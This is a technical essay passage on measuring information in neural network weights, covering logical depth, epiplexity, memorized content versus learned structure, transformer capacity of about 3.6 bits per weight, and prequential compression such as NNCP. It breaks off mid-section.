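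Charles Bennett proposed logical depth in 1988 to measure this work. *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2013) defines the depth of a string x, for a given allowance b, as the shortest running time of any program for x that has K(x) + b bits. Without the allowance, the depth would depend only on the shortest program, which might be far slower than one a few bits longer.

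A string of a million ones has little depth because a short loop prints it quickly. A million coin tosses also have little depth, because the shortest program that prints them just contains the results. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) contrasts the string of ones with the binary digits of π, which also have a short program but take more work to compute.

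AlphaZero's weights are probably deep when b is small. Once b is large enough to allow a full list of the weights, the depth drops to the time needed to print them. For values of b in between, the depth is unknown. A program of 2 million bits might produce the same weights in a minute, and no general method could rule this out. Antunes and colleagues prove that increasing b by one bit can sometimes reduce the depth enormously, and that no program can compute the largest such reduction.

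Depth doesn't measure useful structure either. A network trained for a month on pseudorandom labels may be as deep as one trained for a month on real labels.

Another approach is to limit the program's running time. The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. If t is too small for a training run, this rules out the program that repeats the run, and the shortest remaining program may be nearly as long as a list of the weights. But a pseudorandom generator is fast, so its output has a small Kᵗ as well as a small K.

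### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues limit the computing time in a different way, using a two-part code. They consider a source of data X and all programs P that can work as a predictor within a time limit T. Such a program must be able to compute the probability of any string and to generate samples, both within the limit. Let P* be the one with the smallest total

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the length of the program and E is the average over the data. The first part of this minimum, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the source, S_T(X). The second part is its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), the average number of bits needed to encode the data with P*. In the intended reading, S_T measures the structure that an observer with limited time can find, and H_T whatever still looks random to that observer.

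For n tosses of a fair coin, P* is a very short program that gives every string the same probability, so S_T is tiny and H_T is about n. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, S_T and H_T are both tiny.

The output of a good pseudorandom generator gets nearly the same values as coin tosses, which is not the case under K or Kᵗ. If a fast program could compress the output noticeably, checking whether it compresses would distinguish it from true randomness, but a good generator passes every fast test. A generator that turns a random 256-bit seed into a million bits therefore raises the time-bounded entropy from about 256 bits to almost a million. Deterministic computation can thus add information for an observer with limited time, although it can't under K.

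A computation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues tested this with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and eight bits are enough to specify any of the 2⁸ = 256 rules.

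The experiment used rows of 64 cells and ran each rule for 48 steps. Transformers with one to nine layers then learned to predict the final row from the first. The researchers estimated the two quantities for 100 million tokens of final rows using requential coding, a code whose length grows with how much a model learns during training.

| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training loss |
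|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor | Low | Low | Quickly reached its minimum |
| 30 | Flips the left neighbor if the cell or its right neighbor is 1 | Maximal | Almost none | Made no progress |
| 54 | Flips the cell if either neighbor is 1 | Medium | High | Kept falling slowly |

The programs that generate the three datasets differ only in the choice of the eight outputs, so they are equally long and K is nearly the same for all three. Rule 15 is easy because each value moves one cell to the right and flips at every step. After 48 flips it is back to its original value, so the model only has to learn how far it has moved. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the transformers learned nothing useful. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a model can keep learning more about how they behave.

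Finzi and colleagues also trained models on rule 54 that write out the intermediate rows before the final one. With a small compute budget, these did worse than models that predicted the final row directly. Above a certain budget they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned the rule itself and were applying it step by step. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, since the rule takes far fewer bits to describe than a collection of patterns and collisions.

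This raises a problem for the first experiment as well. Simulating 48 steps on 64 cells takes only 3,072 cell updates, which is less work than a transformer with a million weights does for a single token. The definition of epiplexity covers all programs within the time limit, and an ordinary simulator runs well within that limit. By this definition, all three rules should have almost no epiplexity and almost no time-bounded entropy given the first row. The measured values reflect what transformers learned when they had to predict the last row directly.

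Finzi and colleagues mention that one could restrict the definition to models that a particular training method can reach, and their measurements fit that version better. They list the fixed architecture among the sources of error and expect its effect to be small in most cases, but the effect is large for these automata, at least if the aim is to measure epiplexity as they define it.

Exhaustive search in chess is a better example of a short program that the time limit excludes. A program that searched every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game would play perfectly, and it would need only a few lines of code beyond the rules, but no computer could finish the search. A player with limited time has to know something about openings, the value of the pieces and common tactics. AlphaZero's weights contain such knowledge, even though a million bits are enough to describe them.

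## Separating memorized content from learned structure

Algorithmic mutual information measures how much two objects have in common. For the weights w and the training data d it is

I(w:d) = K(w) − K(w|d),

the number of bits that having the data saves in describing the weights. The conditional bound limits K(w|d) to the length of the seed and training code plus a constant, so

I(w:d) ≥ K(w) − K(s) − K(c) − O(1).

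The seed and code for Open-1B take about 32 million bits. However large K(w) is for that model, all but at most about 32 million bits of it are information about the training data.

By the symmetry of information, I(w:d) also equals K(d) − K(d|w). In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi makes this equality hold up to a constant by giving the receiver the shortest program for an object instead of the object itself. I(w:d) counts learned structure and memorized content together.

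### Conditioning on the source

To separate them, one can ask how much the weights reveal about the data to someone who already knows the source. Let P be a complete description of the source, including the probability of every possible example. The memorized content is then

I(w:d|P) = K(w|P) − K(w|d,P),

and the learned structure is I(w:P) = K(w) − K(w|P). Together they make up nearly all of I(w:d), because

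K(w) − K(w|d) = I(w:P) + I(w:d|P) − [K(w|d) − K(w|d,P)].

The bracketed term is the information about the weights that the source adds once the data is known. It can't exceed K(w|d), which is at most the length of the seed and code.

As an example, take 10,000 inputs with two possible labels each. One of 2²⁰ rules on an agreed list produces the labels, and a random process then flips 5% of them. Both sender and receiver have the inputs, the seed and the training code. Naming the rule takes 20 bits. For someone who knows the rule, each label still takes

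0.05 log₂(1/0.05) + 0.95 log₂(1/0.95) ≈ 0.2864 bits,

so the flips take about 2,864 bits and the labels 2,884 bits in all. The table compares three networks, counting only the information in their predictions.

| Network | Bits for the labels, given the network | Learned structure | Memorized content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2,884 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the rule | 2,864 | 20 | 0 |
| Fits every label | 0 | 20 | 2,864 |

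The conditional bound is the same for all three, apart from the step count. The network that follows the rule gets 95% of the training labels right and 95% of new labels produced the same way. The network that fits every training label averages at most 95% on new ones.

It may do much worse than that. A lookup table that guesses at random on new inputs also fits every label and contains the 20 bits of structure. Anyone can recover the rule by checking all million rules on the list against the table, since the right one agrees with about 9,500 of the stored labels and an unrelated one with about 5,000. So I(w:P) measures how much information about the source the weights contain, whether or not the network uses it.

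### Digits that don't affect the predictions

The exact weights can contain more information about the flipped labels than the predictions do. Each flipped label slightly changes a gradient during training, which changes the last digits of the weights even if the finished network's predictions follow the rule. A receiver with unlimited computing time could repeat the training run for each of the roughly 2^2,864 likely sets of flips and keep the set that reproduces the weight file bit for bit. With 100,000 weights of 16 bits there are 2^1,600,000 possible files, so two sets of flips will rarely produce the same one unless rounding erases the difference. Measured by its exact weights, the rule-following network therefore contains nearly as much memorized content as the network that fits every label.

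Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, avoid this problem by adding noise to the weights. If a change to a weight doesn't affect the loss, they count that weight as containing no information about the task. Their definition uses a distribution R over weights, fixed before anyone sees the data, and a distribution Q of noisy weights, chosen afterwards. Q minimizes

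E[loss under Q] + β KL(Q‖R),

and KL(Q‖R) at the minimum is the information in the weights. The number β sets the price of information relative to loss. At β = 1, the sum is the cost of sending the labels together with the weights, stated only as precisely as the noise allows.

Suppose R is a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a trained weight equals 1. If the network tolerates noise of 0.1 in that weight, the weight takes 3.3 bits to describe. If it tolerates only 0.001, the weight takes 10 bits. In the noisy-rule example, a little noise would wipe out the digits that record the flips without changing the rule-following network's predictions, so those digits would no longer count toward the description length.

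The result depends on the choice of R and the form of the noise, as Achille and colleagues accept. They also point out that the millions of weights in a typical network take far more bits to encode than the labels do, so they look at how the number of bits changes with β instead of at any single value.

### Memorization as a term in the loss

This measure still doesn't separate memorized content from learned structure. In earlier work, Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, split the training loss into four terms. With x for the inputs, y for the labels and P for the source,

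loss = H(y|x,P) + I(P;y|x,w) + KL(p‖q) − I(y;w|x,P).

Here H is entropy and I with a semicolon is Shannon's mutual information, both averages over random draws of the data.

- H(y|x,P) is the noise in the labels, which remains even for someone who knows the source.
- I(P;y|x,w) is what the labels reveal about the source but the weights fail to capture.
- KL(p‖q) is the cost of poor predictions, where p is the best prediction that anyone could make from the weights and q is the network's own.
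- I(y;w|x,P) is the memorized content.

In the noisy-rule example, an untrained network that gives every label a probability of one half has a loss of 2,864 + 20 + 7,116 − 0 = 10,000 bits. The network that follows the rule has a loss of 2,864 bits, all from the first term. The network that fits every label has a loss of 2,864 − 2,864 = 0 bits. Memorized content is the only term with a minus sign, so training that only minimizes the loss favors memorization.

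Adding training examples also increases memorized content much more than learned structure. With 20,000 labels instead of 10,000, the rule still takes 20 bits, but the flips take 5,728. Achille and Soatto prove more generally that the information needed to learn the source stays below a constant, while the information needed to overfit grows in proportion to the number of examples.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with partly or wholly random labels, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. On 30,000 images, the information in the weights rose with the share of random labels. Fully random labels added about 3 nats (4.3 bits) per image, compared with the 2.3 nats needed to record a random choice among ten labels. An excess of this size isn't surprising, because the measurement is an upper bound with an arbitrary constant, so only differences between networks are meaningful.

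A further experiment added β times the information in the weights to the loss. Memorizing a random label lowers the original loss by 2.3 nats and adds at least 2.3 nats of information, so it should lower the total only when β is below 1. Three different architectures trained on 10,000 randomly labeled images all switched abruptly from fitting the labels to ignoring them near β = 1. With real labels, the network still fitted the data without overfitting much over a wide range of β above 1.

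### When a learner has to memorize

Memorized content may sound like waste that better training would remove. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove that for some tasks it isn't. They consider n examples of d bits each and show that every learner with nearly the best possible accuracy must satisfy

I(X;M|P) = H(X|P) − H(X|M,P) = Ω(nd),

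where X is the dataset, M the trained model and P the source. The symbol Ω(nd) means at least some fixed fraction of nd. The model thus contains a fixed fraction of all the bits in the dataset, and these are bits that tell someone who knows the source nothing new about the task. The result holds for any learning algorithm and any type of model.

In one task, the learner sorts examples into clusters. Each cluster fixes the values of a few positions, and all other positions are random. Suppose an example has 1,000 positions, each cluster fixes 100 of them, and the learner has seen one example from each cluster. A new example from the same cluster as a stored one agrees with it in about 550 positions, the 100 fixed ones and half of the rest. An example from another cluster agrees in about 500, give or take 16. The learner can't tell which 100 positions matter, so it has to keep all 1,000, although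 900 are noise.

Storing fewer positions of each example makes the learner's answers worse. With all positions stored, the new example is expected to match its own cluster in 550 positions, and on average 0.16 of the 200 other clusters would match it that well by chance. If the learner keeps only 500 positions of each stored example, the expected match falls to 275, and about 2.5 of the 200 other clusters would reach that by chance.

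With more data, the learner no longer needs to memorize. After 20 examples from a cluster, it can see which positions never change. Storing 30 of them takes about 330 bits, and an example from another cluster has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching all 30. The difference in storage grows with the length of the examples. With a million positions, about 3,200 of them fixed, a learner with one example has to store a large part of a million bits, while a learner with many examples needs only about 630 bits.

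A learner who knew P could ignore the data and write down the best classifier, and I(X;M|P) would be zero, so the memorization comes from not knowing P. Brown and colleagues assume that the clusters are independent, which is a strong simplification for text or photographs, but they think weaker versions of the result would hold without this assumption. They also prove that for some tasks the model must contain a subset of the examples almost completely. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for long binary examples when only one of them is relevant.

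The theorem implies that differentially private training must lose accuracy on these tasks, because it limits how much any single example can affect the model, which also limits I(X;M|P). The examples whose privacy is most at risk are the only ones of their kind in the dataset. Brown and colleagues trained simple classifiers on synthetic clusters and recovered such examples with great success, for instance by searching for the input that a classifier assigned most confidently to a given cluster.

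### Sophistication

All these measures need a description of the source, which nobody has for English text or photographs. Kolmogorov proposed in 1974 to divide the information in a single string without one. The first part of the description is a set S that contains the string x, and the second part is the position of x in S. The structure function gives the shortest possible second part when the first part has at most α bits:

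h(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }.

Finzi and colleagues discuss a related quantity called sophistication. The sophistication of x is the smallest K(S) for any set S in which x is a typical member, meaning that no description of x given S is much shorter than its position in S. A sequence of ten thousand coin tosses is typical of the set of all strings of that length. That set takes almost no bits to describe, so the sequence's sophistication is close to zero.

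In the noisy-rule example, describing the set of all labelings that differ from the right rule in about 5% of places takes about 20 bits, and identifying the actual labels within it takes another 2,864. Describing a set that contains only the actual labels takes 2,884 bits, and identifying them within it takes none. The first set seems to separate structure from noise correctly.

But a simpler set contains all labelings that differ by about 5% from at least one rule on the list. Given the list, this set takes almost no bits to describe. It has about 2²⁰ times as many members as the set for a single rule, so specifying the labels' position in it takes 2,884 bits, and the total description is just as short. The labels are also typical of this set, so their sophistication is close to zero and the choice of rule counts as noise. In the same way, English grammar would count as noise if the set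 covered a broad enough range of possible languages.

Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, proves that for nearly every string one could expect to meet, a very simple set already gives a two-part code whose total length is close to the minimum. The exceptions contain a lot of information about the halting sequence, an uncomputable infinite list of which programs eventually stop. Epstein concludes that two-part codes need to restrict which models they allow, as the minimum description length principle does.

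Vitányi studies the version of sophistication in which the first part is a program instead of a set, and requires that program to halt on every input. Otherwise, the first part could always be a general-purpose computer and the second part the shortest program for x, so every x would count as unsophisticated.

Vitányi also proves that highly sophisticated strings exist, including some in which almost all the information is structure. However, nobody can prove that a particular string is one of them. A string's sophistication can't exceed its Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, so a proof of high sophistication would also be a proof of high complexity, which Chaitin's theorem rules out above a certain limit. Finzi and colleagues put that limit at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases. For AlphaZero the difficulty isn't even one of proof, since a run description of about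 a million bits already limits the sophistication of its weights. (Such problems are part of the reason why Finzi and colleagues defined epiplexity with a limit on computing time.)

### Unintended memorization

Morris and colleagues replace the unknown source with a reference model, usually another language model trained on much more data. Their measure applies to a single example x and a single trained model w. With r for the reference model, the unintended memorization of x is

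K(x|r) − K(x|r,w),

or the number of bits that the trained model saves in describing x for someone who already has the reference model. Whatever else w reveals about x counts as generalization. Averaged over random datasets, this agrees with the Shannon version used by Brown and colleagues up to a constant.

Nobody can compute these values of K, so Morris and colleagues use the code length log₂(1/p) instead, where p is the probability that a model gives x. For a receiver who has both models, they use whichever gives x the higher probability. The estimate then becomes

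max(0, log₂ (p_w(x) / p_r(x))).

For example, a reference model that gives each digit of a ten-digit telephone number a probability of 1/10 needs 33.2 bits to encode the number. If the trained model gives the whole number a probability of one half, it needs only one bit, so it has memorized 32.2 bits. If both models can work out 2¹⁰⁰, the 31 digits of the answer count as zero memorized bits, even if they appeared in the training data. An extraction test would count them as memorized because it only checks whether the model can produce a string.

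This estimate also avoids the problem of the weights' last digits, because it uses only the model's predictions. But it is a difference between two upper bounds on K, so it can be too high or too low. If the reference model describes x poorly, the estimate includes information that a better reference model would have captured, and so overstates how much the trained model memorized.

Adding up the estimates for single examples can also miss information about combinations of examples. If the weights recorded only whether two random labels were equal, they would contain one bit about the pair and nothing about either label alone. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent examples, the memorization of individual examples adds up to at most the memorization of the whole dataset, which is at most the information in the weights.

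### Capacity

Random data avoids the reference problem because its source is known exactly and there is nothing to generalize. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token has 11 bits of information, so each sequence has 704 bits. The models memorized more as the dataset grew, until they reached a plateau at their capacity.

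A model with 6.86 million weights in BF16 memorized up to 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 sequences. Across 16 model sizes, mean capacity in BF16 was 3.51 bits per weight, and individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. A straight line fitted to the BF16 results gave 3.64, the source of the paper's headline figure of 3.6. Training in a 32-bit format raised the mean only to 3.83, so doubling the size of the weight file increased capacity by about 9%.

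The estimate was tested by varying the sequence length or vocabulary size while keeping the number of sequences fixed. The predicted memorization was off by less than 2% on average.

A lossless compressor that works on one number at a time reduces a 16-bit weight to about 10.6 bits. Content the model can recite accounts for only about a third of these. Many of the others may be left over from the random initial weights or record details of training that don't affect the predictions.

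The figure also puts a rough limit on how much a large model can memorize. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights would have a capacity of about 28 billion bits, or 3.5 gigabytes. It trained on 15 trillion tokens, so even if it learned no structure, it could memorize only one bit per 536 tokens on average. This estimate extrapolates from models about a thousand times smaller, and the model could still have memorized particular passages completely.

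### Real text

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on deduplicated web text in sequences of 64 tokens. They measured memorization against a larger reference model. With larger datasets, memorization first rose as the trained model filled its capacity, then fell as it began to generalize.

Text with rare words made up a disproportionate share of the memorized content. In a model with 20 million weights, 17 of the 20 most memorized sequences contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew text. The model could complete one Japanese sequence from its first token alone. On the largest datasets, however, the model on average completed training sequences hardly more often than sequences it had never seen, so Morris and colleagues attributed the successful completions to generalization.

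The capacity figure also helps explain double descent, in which test loss rises and then falls as the dataset or the model grows. In these experiments, test loss peaked when the dataset held about as much information as the model could store. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store every example separately has to use what the examples have in common. Where the peak occurs supports this explanation but doesn't show that limited capacity is the cause.

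Membership inference tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest method guesses that it was if the model's loss on the text is below a cutoff. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts this method's score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, from the ratio of model capacity to dataset size. They then tested the curve on two larger models.

| Model | Training sequences | Predicted score | Observed score |
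|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 1.56 billion weights | 19 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| | 77 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| | 171 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Smaller GPT-2, 124 million weights | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The curve fits well at the ends but is off by up to nine points in the middle. At 64 tokens per sequence, the runs with a predicted score of 0.55 were trained on only about 7 tokens per weight. Most current models are trained on far more, so the membership attack should do no better than guessing on an average piece of their training text. Detecting that a sequence was in the training data is also easier than extracting it. In some runs, the attack scored 0.97 even though the model couldn't complete a single training sequence.

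### The choice of reference model

A weak reference model makes memorization look larger than it is. If the reference model couldn't do arithmetic and guessed each digit of 2¹⁰⁰ at random, the trained model would seem to have memorized 103 bits when it had only learned to multiply.

A strong reference model can hide memorization. Suppose a small model needs 210 bits to encode a sentence from its training data, but would have needed 230 if it had never seen the sentence. A larger reference model needs 200. The small model has learned 20 bits from the sentence, but its estimated memorization is zero because the reference model still needs fewer bits. This effect could explain part of the fall in measured memorization on large datasets, where the small models did worse on average than the larger reference model.

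Morris and colleagues also used a reference of the same size as the trained model, which makes the comparison fairer. But they trained it on the entire dataset, so it too may have memorized some of the examples being tested. A reference trained on everything except x would avoid this, but would require a separate training run for each example or group of examples.

Even with a perfect reference, whether content counts as memorized depends on the choice of source. A famous poem appears on thousands of web pages, so if the source is the web, the poem is one of its regularities and the bits that store it are learned structure. If the source is the English language, the same bits are memorized content. Anyone measuring memorization for copyright or privacy has to choose the source first.

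### How capacity depends on training

Later measurements of capacity differ a good deal. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. They searched for the narrowest network that could learn every fact, tuning many more settings than earlier studies had. On the six largest datasets, which contained 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight.

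This doesn't contradict the figure of 3.6 bits per weight, because Basareh and colleagues required the network to get every fact right, while Morris and colleagues counted partial knowledge of sequences that the model couldn't recite. The result also depends on which weights are counted. In the largest network, 99% of the weights were in the table that holds a list of numbers for each word. Leaving that table out would raise the figure from 2.2 bits per weight to 152.

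Basareh and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including the one by Morris and colleagues, for tuning only the step size and batch size and for training for a fixed number of steps. With a fixed number of steps, the model sees each example fewer times when the dataset is larger. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that transformers stored 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit per weight after 100 times.

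The fixed number of steps is probably not a serious problem for the figure of 3.6, though. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences in each. A dataset of 35,700 sequences is just enough to fill the model with 6.86 million weights, and at that size the model would see each sequence more than 57,000 times. Too little tuning is the more plausible weakness. It would mean that the true capacity is higher, and Morris and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound.

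Tuning also affected how much structure the networks learned. In one dataset, every fact came with its mirror image, such as "A is a sibling of B" and "B is a sibling of A". A network that learns this symmetry needs to store only half the facts. With the limited tuning of earlier studies, networks needed the same width for these facts as for unrelated ones, which suggests that they stored both halves separately. With full tuning, they needed less width for the mirrored facts than for unrelated ones in all datasets of 360 facts or more. How much of the same data a network memorizes can therefore depend on the hyperparameters.

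Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small two-layer transformers trained on random labels and found that they memorized only about 0.785 bits per weight. They used this figure to test the natural guess that a network groks whenever it has room to memorize the data.

For division modulo 113, a training set with half of all equations contains 6,328 equations, and memorizing their answers would take about 43,300 bits. Storing that many bits should require about 55,000 weights. But networks well above this size still generalized without memorizing first, so spare capacity alone didn't lead to grokking.

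Speed better predicted the network size at which grokking begins. Song and Ye measured how long networks took to fit random labels and found that it took about 12 × e^(11.1 f) passes over the data, where f is the share of the network's capacity that the labels fill. This is about 37 passes at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half. Larger networks therefore memorize the same data much faster, while the time they need to generalize falls more slowly. Grokking began near the size at which memorizing became faster than generalizing. The fitted curves also implied that no network of any size would grok reliably for primes above about 168. For 197 and 199, none of the sizes that Song and Ye tried grokked with all ten seeds.

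## Compressing the data with the model while it trains

Most of a language model's run description is data, so making the description much shorter requires a better code for the data. The trained network would predict the data very well, but the receiver doesn't have that network yet. A prequential code instead predicts each batch with the network as it is at that point in training. The earlier figure of 1.5 trillion bits for Open-1B's data is somewhat too low for a receiver who starts from nothing, because it used the finished model's loss.

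### One batch at a time

The sender and the receiver both compute the untrained model P₀ from the seed and the training code. They then repeat three steps for each batch Xₜ:

1. The sender encodes the batch with an arithmetic coder that uses the current model's probabilities. This takes log₂(1/Pₜ(Xₜ)) bits.
2. The receiver has the same Pₜ and decodes the batch.
3. Both train on the batch with the same update rule, which gives both of them Pₜ₊₁.

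After T batches, the receiver has all the data and the sender's exact weights, although the sender never transmitted a weight. The total length is

L = Σ log₂(1/Pₜ(Xₜ)), summed from t = 0 to T − 1.

Each term is the loss on a batch that the model hasn't trained on yet. Training programs usually log this loss anyway, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). On a graph of loss per token against tokens seen, L is the area under the curve.

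The bound on the weights becomes

K(w) ≤ K(s) + K(c) + L + O(1),

which is the run description with the run itself as the compressor for its data. The two sides' arithmetic must agree to the last bit, because a mismatch can make the receiver decode a wrong symbol and then train on it.

A model with a single adjustable number shows how this works. Laplace's rule sets the probability that the next symbol is a 1 to (ones so far + 1)/(symbols so far + 2). For the string 001, the three symbols get probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, so the string takes log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits. The earlier string of 2,000 ones and 8,000 zeros takes 7,226 bits, regardless of the order of the symbols. A fixed predictor with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 took 7,219 bits, but the receiver had to know those probabilities beforehand. Learning them from the string takes about 7 extra bits.

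The word "prequential" is short for "predictive sequential" and comes from the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed in 1984 judging a statistical method by how well it forecasts each observation from the ones before it. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes prequential coding as this kind of evaluation with a logarithmic score. Qiu and colleagues also credit Jorma Rissanen, who published on universal coding and prediction in 1984.

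### NNCP

*Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks* (Bellard, 2019) presents NNCP, a file compressor that uses a neural network to compress data while the network trains on it. The decoder repeats every update the encoder made, so the compressed file contains no weights. The usual test file is enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia.

*NNCP v2* (Bellard, 2021) describes the second version, which uses a transformer. The table gives sizes for release 2.1, whose large model has 187 million weights. The sizes of the gzip file and the decompressor come from Mahoney's ranking, the *Large Text Compression Benchmark*.

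| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| enwik9 | 1,000,000,000 |
| List of the 187 million weights at 16 bits | 374,000,000 |
| enwik9 compressed with gzip | 322,591,995 |
| enwik9 compressed with NNCP 2.1 | 112,219,309 |
| NNCP 2.1 decompressor, without PyTorch | 100,046 |

The compressed file is less than a third as long as the list of weights, yet the receiver gets both the weights and a billion bytes of text from it. It uses 4.8 bits per weight, less than half of the roughly 10.6 bits that a lossless weight compressor needs. The unconditional bound is therefore useful for this network. The model is large for its data, with only 5.3 bytes of text per weight, well below the break-even point.

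A two-part code would do badly here. The 16-bit weights alone would take more space than gzip needs for the whole text.

NNCP 2.1 also retrains on text it has already processed. After every 500,000 symbols, it retrains on the latest 10 million, so it makes about 20 passes over the data. This adds nothing to the file because the receiver already has that text.

This method is slow. Mahoney's figures imply that NNCP 2.1 took six days to decompress enwik9, while gzip takes about 17 seconds. NNCP 3.2, from 2023, takes 2.8 days. In March 2026 it was still first in Mahoney's ranking, at 107,261,318 bytes including the decompressor.

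The size of the compressed file depends on how fast the network learns as well as on how well it eventually predicts. In the first version of NNCP, the transformer predicted about as well as an LSTM, an older type of network, by the end of the text, but it produced a slightly larger file because it learned more slowly at the start.

### Labels for images

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several codes for sending the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to a receiver who already has the images. In the prequential code, the sender and receiver share a random seed and retrain the network only at certain points. For CIFAR-10, they retrain after 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 40,960 labels. The sender uses log₂ 10 bits for each of the first 10 labels, then encodes each later block of labels with the network trained on all the labels before it.

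The alternatives were a variational code and two-part codes, which encode the weights first. The variational code encodes the weights only as precisely as the predictions require, and its total length is like the sum that Achille and colleagues use at β = 1. One of the two-part codes, the random-subspace code, encodes the weights as a short list of numbers, like the list v in the experiments by Lotfi and colleagues.

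| Code | MNIST, thousand bits | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10, thousand bits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
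| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures are lower limits because they leave out the bits needed to encode the labels once the receiver has the model. For the variational code on MNIST, Blier and Ollivier also give 24.1 thousand bits elsewhere in the paper. With either figure, the prequential code is far shorter, and its networks also predict best.

On CIFAR-10, the prequential code takes 0.9 bits per label instead of 3.3. If the sender and receiver agree on the seed and training code in advance, 45,300 bits are enough to rebuild the network trained on the true labels. A network that fits truly random labels needs at least about 166,000 bits, so the true labels allow a much shorter description.

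Classical theory predicts no such advantage for the prequential code. Under strong assumptions, Bayesian, two-part and some prequential codes all have a length of about

nH(Y|X) + (d/2) log₂ n

for n labels and d adjustable numbers, where H(Y|X) is the unpredictable part of each label. The string of ones and zeros fits this formula, since half of log₂ 10,000 is 6.6 bits, the cost of learning one probability. A network with a million weights and 50,000 labels would need 7.8 million bits for the second term alone. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually violate all the assumptions behind the formula.

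Prequential codes also have a weakness, called the catch-up phenomenon. A large network trained on very few labels can assign high probability to wrong labels for the next examples. The best CIFAR-10 network predicted better than chance after 1,000 labels, but it took 5,000 labels to make up for the bits it had lost earlier. If the sender switches to whichever of four models is best for each block, the total code length falls from 45,300 to 34,600 bits. Keeping one architecture and choosing how long to train it before each block gives 34,900 bits.

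### Random labels

Blier and Ollivier also used the variational code on MNIST with random labels. Information in the weights made up about half of the description length when the labels were true. With random labels, that information fell to zero, and the description length rose to that of a plain list of the labels.

They conclude that such a network has learned nothing. That is right for the variationally trained network, which ignored the labels, but not for a network that fits random labels through ordinary training, because its weights must contain the labels.

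Whatever model it uses, a code is very unlikely to compress random labels to much less than the length of a plain list. Blier and Ollivier show this with the counting argument used for coin tosses. If the 60,000 labels of MNIST are random, the chance of saving more than 21 bits is at most about one in a million.

A prequential code can be much longer than a list of the labels. Suppose a network has memorized all the random labels so far and, for the next image, gives one class a probability of 91% and the other nine 1% each. Its guess is right a tenth of the time, so the label takes 6 bits on average, compared with 3.3 in the list. At that rate, the labels of CIFAR-10 would take about 300,000 bits.

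### Entropy and approximation error

Let P* be the true distribution of the batches. The cost of a batch x splits into two parts:

log(1/Pₜ(x)) = log(1/P*(x)) + log(P*(x)/Pₜ(x)).

Averaged over batches from the source, the first part is the source's entropy and the second is a KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore write the expected total as

E[L] = Σ H(Xₜ) + Σ E[KL(P*‖Pₜ)].

They call the first sum the data entropy and the second the approximation error. The approximation error per batch shrinks as the model improves, but the entropy per batch stays the same, because even a perfect model couldn't always predict the writer's next word. The first sum therefore grows as long as new data arrives.

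For the ones and zeros, the entropy is 0.722 bits per symbol. After 10,000 symbols, the data entropy is 7,219 bits and the approximation error is about 7 bits. After a million symbols, the data entropy is about 721,900 bits and the error about 10 bits. The message is now 100 times longer, but the model has only learned the same probability a little more precisely.

With text, this method can waste a huge number of bits. Suppose the source has an entropy of 3 bits per token and the model matches the source perfectly before training starts. The model has nothing left to learn, yet sending a trillion tokens still takes 3 trillion bits. Some of these bits end up in the last digits of the weights, but a weight file can hold only a limited number of them.

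Qiu and colleagues compared datasets of 5 billion tokens each and found that the prequential code had similar lengths for random strings, images and text. Because this length includes the full entropy of the data, it can't show which dataset the model learned the most from.

### The area above the final loss

A common correction subtracts the bits that the same data would take with the finished model:

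estimate = Σ [log₂(1/Pₜ(Xₜ)) − log₂(1/P_T(Xₜ))].

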